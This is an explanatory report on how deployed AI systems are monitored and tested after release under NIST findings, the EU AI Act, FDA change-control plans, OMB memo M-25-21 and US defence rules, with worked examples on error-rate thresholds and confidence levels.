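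| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of wrong approvals |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Requests sent to the wrong server |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, with good outputs? | Whether clerks understand its summaries |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Hidden instructions in invoices |
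| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Whether the logs meet record-keeping rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether small suppliers everywhere get paid later |

Participants complained that they had no standards to check their monitoring against. They often didn't know what to measure, or what to do when they found an anomaly. One said that recording uncertainty was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Rao and colleagues add that people working on AI may be overlooking useful methods from other fields. Alarm statistics such as the cumulative sum are a good example, but a company can't look up how large a rise in the failure rate should set off its alarm.

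Information sharing is also poor. A developer often doesn't know how customers use its model, and customers can't see how the developer built it. Activity logs may contain personal data that neither can legally share. Each public database of AI incidents has its own inclusion criteria, and participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Nobody can estimate a failure rate from these databases, because they omit unreported failures and cases that went well.

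NIST lists the right frequency for monitoring as an open question. Frequent reviews are little use without enough data. The invoice company's audit needs over four months to detect a tripling of wrong approvals, so holding review meetings weekly instead of monthly would barely help.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding duties only for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Approving supplier invoices is not a listed use.

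Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The company that develops the system and puts it on the market, called the provider, must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. It must also take suitable measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to fool the model. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, so a provider can't choose its pass mark after seeing the results, but it can choose a lenient one. The Act doesn't require a confidence level, so a provider could declare an accuracy of 99.9% based on 1,000 test cases or 100,000.

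After release, the AI Act's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024) requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, and the article sets no schedule for it. Organisations that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, report risks and keep its logs for at least six months. This gives providers some of the information that Rao and colleagues found was missing.

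*Article 73* of the AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

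The duties in Article 73 depend on individual events, not on error rates. A provider must report an error that kills a patient even if the system is performing as declared, with an expected error rate of 0.1%. If the error rate triples but nobody suffers serious harm, Article 73 requires nothing, and the provider's own monitoring has to detect the change.

The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that hosts its own model could break this rule by accident, for example through a routine update, so it should keep a copy of the model and settings that were running at the time of the incident. The European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) in September, after the Act's 2 August deadline for the guidance.

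### Which duties apply now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed much of this in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements on testing and accuracy now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

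The postponement doesn't cover the articles on monitoring and incidents, which are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore says both have applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. The dates alone support that reading, but another amended article seems to remove most of its effect. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the classification rules apply, unless the design changes significantly after that date. On that wording, a provider selling a system today has no monitoring duty under the Act yet. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

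The exemption also covers new units of an old design, so a provider could launch a system in November 2027 and sell it for years without the monitoring that Article 72 requires. This makes little sense for learned systems, which can get worse while their design stays the same. The exemption could discourage a provider from making a significant improvement, since that would bring the system under the full rules.

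### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A manufacturer must normally get the agency's permission again before significantly changing a device, which is impractical for a model that needs regular retraining. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can instead use its original application to describe the changes it plans, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

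According to FDA slides, the proposed contents of such a plan include acceptance criteria that the manufacturer defines beforehand. In a hypothetical case, the maker of a device that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 462 of 500 collapsed lungs, which would support a detection rate above 90% at 95% confidence.

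The plan should also limit the number of attempts. A version that detects exactly 90% has about a 4% chance of finding 462 or more. If the maker trains ten such versions and tests each on new images, the chance that at least one passes is about a third. If the maker reuses the same 500 images instead, developers may gradually tailor the model to them.

A change control plan covers updates by the manufacturer. If the manufacturer leaves the model alone while hospitals buy new scanners, the acceptance test may never run. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on this problem, including ways to detect changes in inputs and outputs, in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*. The agency stressed that the request did not communicate any regulatory expectations. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil,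 2026) reports that regulators have no central way to track how the more than 1,600 authorised AI devices perform after release. The FDA has hired ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, to develop a surveillance system.

### Less evidence before release

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper includes options for monitoring in proportion to risk. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a manufacturer may also need to monitor the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which it builds its device. Another company may make that model and can change it without the manufacturer's involvement.

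According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many cases are checked after release. Suppose a device reads 5,000 scans a month. After 300 test cases without an error, its maker can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, or 50 errors a month. After 100 cases without an error, that limit is 3%, or 150 errors a month. If hospitals check another 200 scans in the first month and find no errors, the limit falls to 1% by the end of that month. If they check 20 a month, this takes ten months, and patients bear the extra risk in the meantime.

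The paper sets no requirements. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that an FDA official said the goal is formal guidance, both on generative AI in general and on narrower topics.

### Federal agencies and the military

Rao and colleagues trace the continuous monitoring requirement for US federal agencies to memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum's minimum practices apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A tool that decides benefit claims would normally qualify.

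The agency that uses the system has to monitor it, even if a vendor built it. It must test the system and have people review it periodically, where feasible, to find harm to its performance or security. Monitoring should also detect changes in the system, its data or the context of use. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it.

The memorandum sets no error rate and leaves the schedule to the agency. The stricter 2024 memorandum it replaced required a human review at least once a year and after any significant modification, with new tests under real conditions. An annual test can still miss a fault that lasts six weeks, but auditors can check whether the test was done on time.

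US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to go through testing again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The tests must show that the weapon has kept its safety features and still works as intended. The department also issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and a guidebook on testing during development in February 2025. Neither sets one acceptable error rate for all systems. Military programmes normally have their own minimum performance requirements, set by the buyer rather than the developer.

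The military needs to monitor a weapon's performance in the field as well as test it after each change, because an enemy's changes can also affect performance. For example, if the enemy repaints its vehicles, a recognition model can start to fail even though its software is the same.

### Who chooses the numbers

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA, devices with a change plan | US agencies under M-25-21 | US autonomous weapons |
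|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who monitors or tests** | Provider, with help from users | Manufacturer | Agency using the system | Military |
| **What they check** | Performance and compliance over the system's lifetime | Planned updates; reported harm | Performance, security and adverse effects | Safety features and performance after changes |
| **How often** | Provider decides | At each planned update | Agency decides | After relevant changes |
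| **What must follow** | Report serious incidents, investigate and correct | Hold back updates that fail; report deaths and serious injuries | Reduce the harm; stop using a non-compliant system | Test again |
| **Tolerated rate** | Provider sets it | Manufacturer proposes, FDA reviews | Agency sets it | Each programme's requirements |
| **Confidence level** | None stated | Manufacturer proposes, FDA reviews | None stated | Each programme's test plan |
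| **Re-test trigger** | Substantial modification | A planned update; other significant changes need a new application | Agency sets it | Change in operating state |

None of these regimes sets a general error rate or confidence level. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA's change plans work in much the same way.

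Security agencies have been more willing to set fixed numbers. For example, CISA's BOD 26-04 gives federal agencies exact deadlines for repairing software flaws. A deadline is easier to standardise than an error rate because three days is the same for every system.

### Fixed thresholds or provider discretion

The FDA sets a tolerated error rate and a confidence level for one narrow kind of device, the continuous glucose monitor that can send its readings to an insulin pump. The lower 95% confidence bound on the share of readings within 20% of a reference measurement must exceed 87%. With 1,000 independent readings, about 888 must be that close. Testing fewer readings doesn't help a manufacturer pass, because a smaller sample lowers the bound. All manufacturers face the same limit, so a buyer doesn't have to judge whether each one chose a sensible threshold.

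Many people who work with AI want firmer rules. The NIST workshop participants wanted standards for monitoring, and the Toulouse certification group behind the 2021 white paper wanted every model's specification to include an acceptable error rate. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. A single error rate for all systems would be hard to justify, and none of these groups is asking for one. A 5% miss rate per video frame may be fine for stop signs, because each sign appears in many frames, but not for a cancer test that a patient takes once.

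The original AI Act required the European Commission to write a binding template for monitoring plans. In 2026, EU legislators dropped this requirement so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisations, and asked instead for guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who give two further reasons for flexibility: suitable measures depend on the use, and a standard written today may be out of date in a year.

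The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes abrupt lines between risk categories, warning that manufacturers would design their products around the lines instead of the actual risk. The Chamber, a business federation, wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, and wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. Its members include device makers and model developers, which would benefit from looser rules. But it also asks for clear, objective criteria and worked examples, because without them manufacturers could describe similar devices differently. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, and that they gave competing advice.

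The objection to sharp cutoffs is weaker for error rates than for risk categories, because any pass mark has to separate nearly identical products. The harder problem is that a maximum error rate means little unless the rule also specifies the test inputs and the confidence level. Otherwise, a vendor could meet almost any limit by testing ten clean digital invoices and reporting no errors.

Giving providers discretion has a similar weakness, since they can choose easy inputs and a lenient threshold. The FDA's change plans reduce this risk because the manufacturer has to commit to its criteria in advance and the agency reviews them. For most of the uses listed in the AI Act, though, providers will carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the Act does not require anyone outside the company to review the threshold before release.
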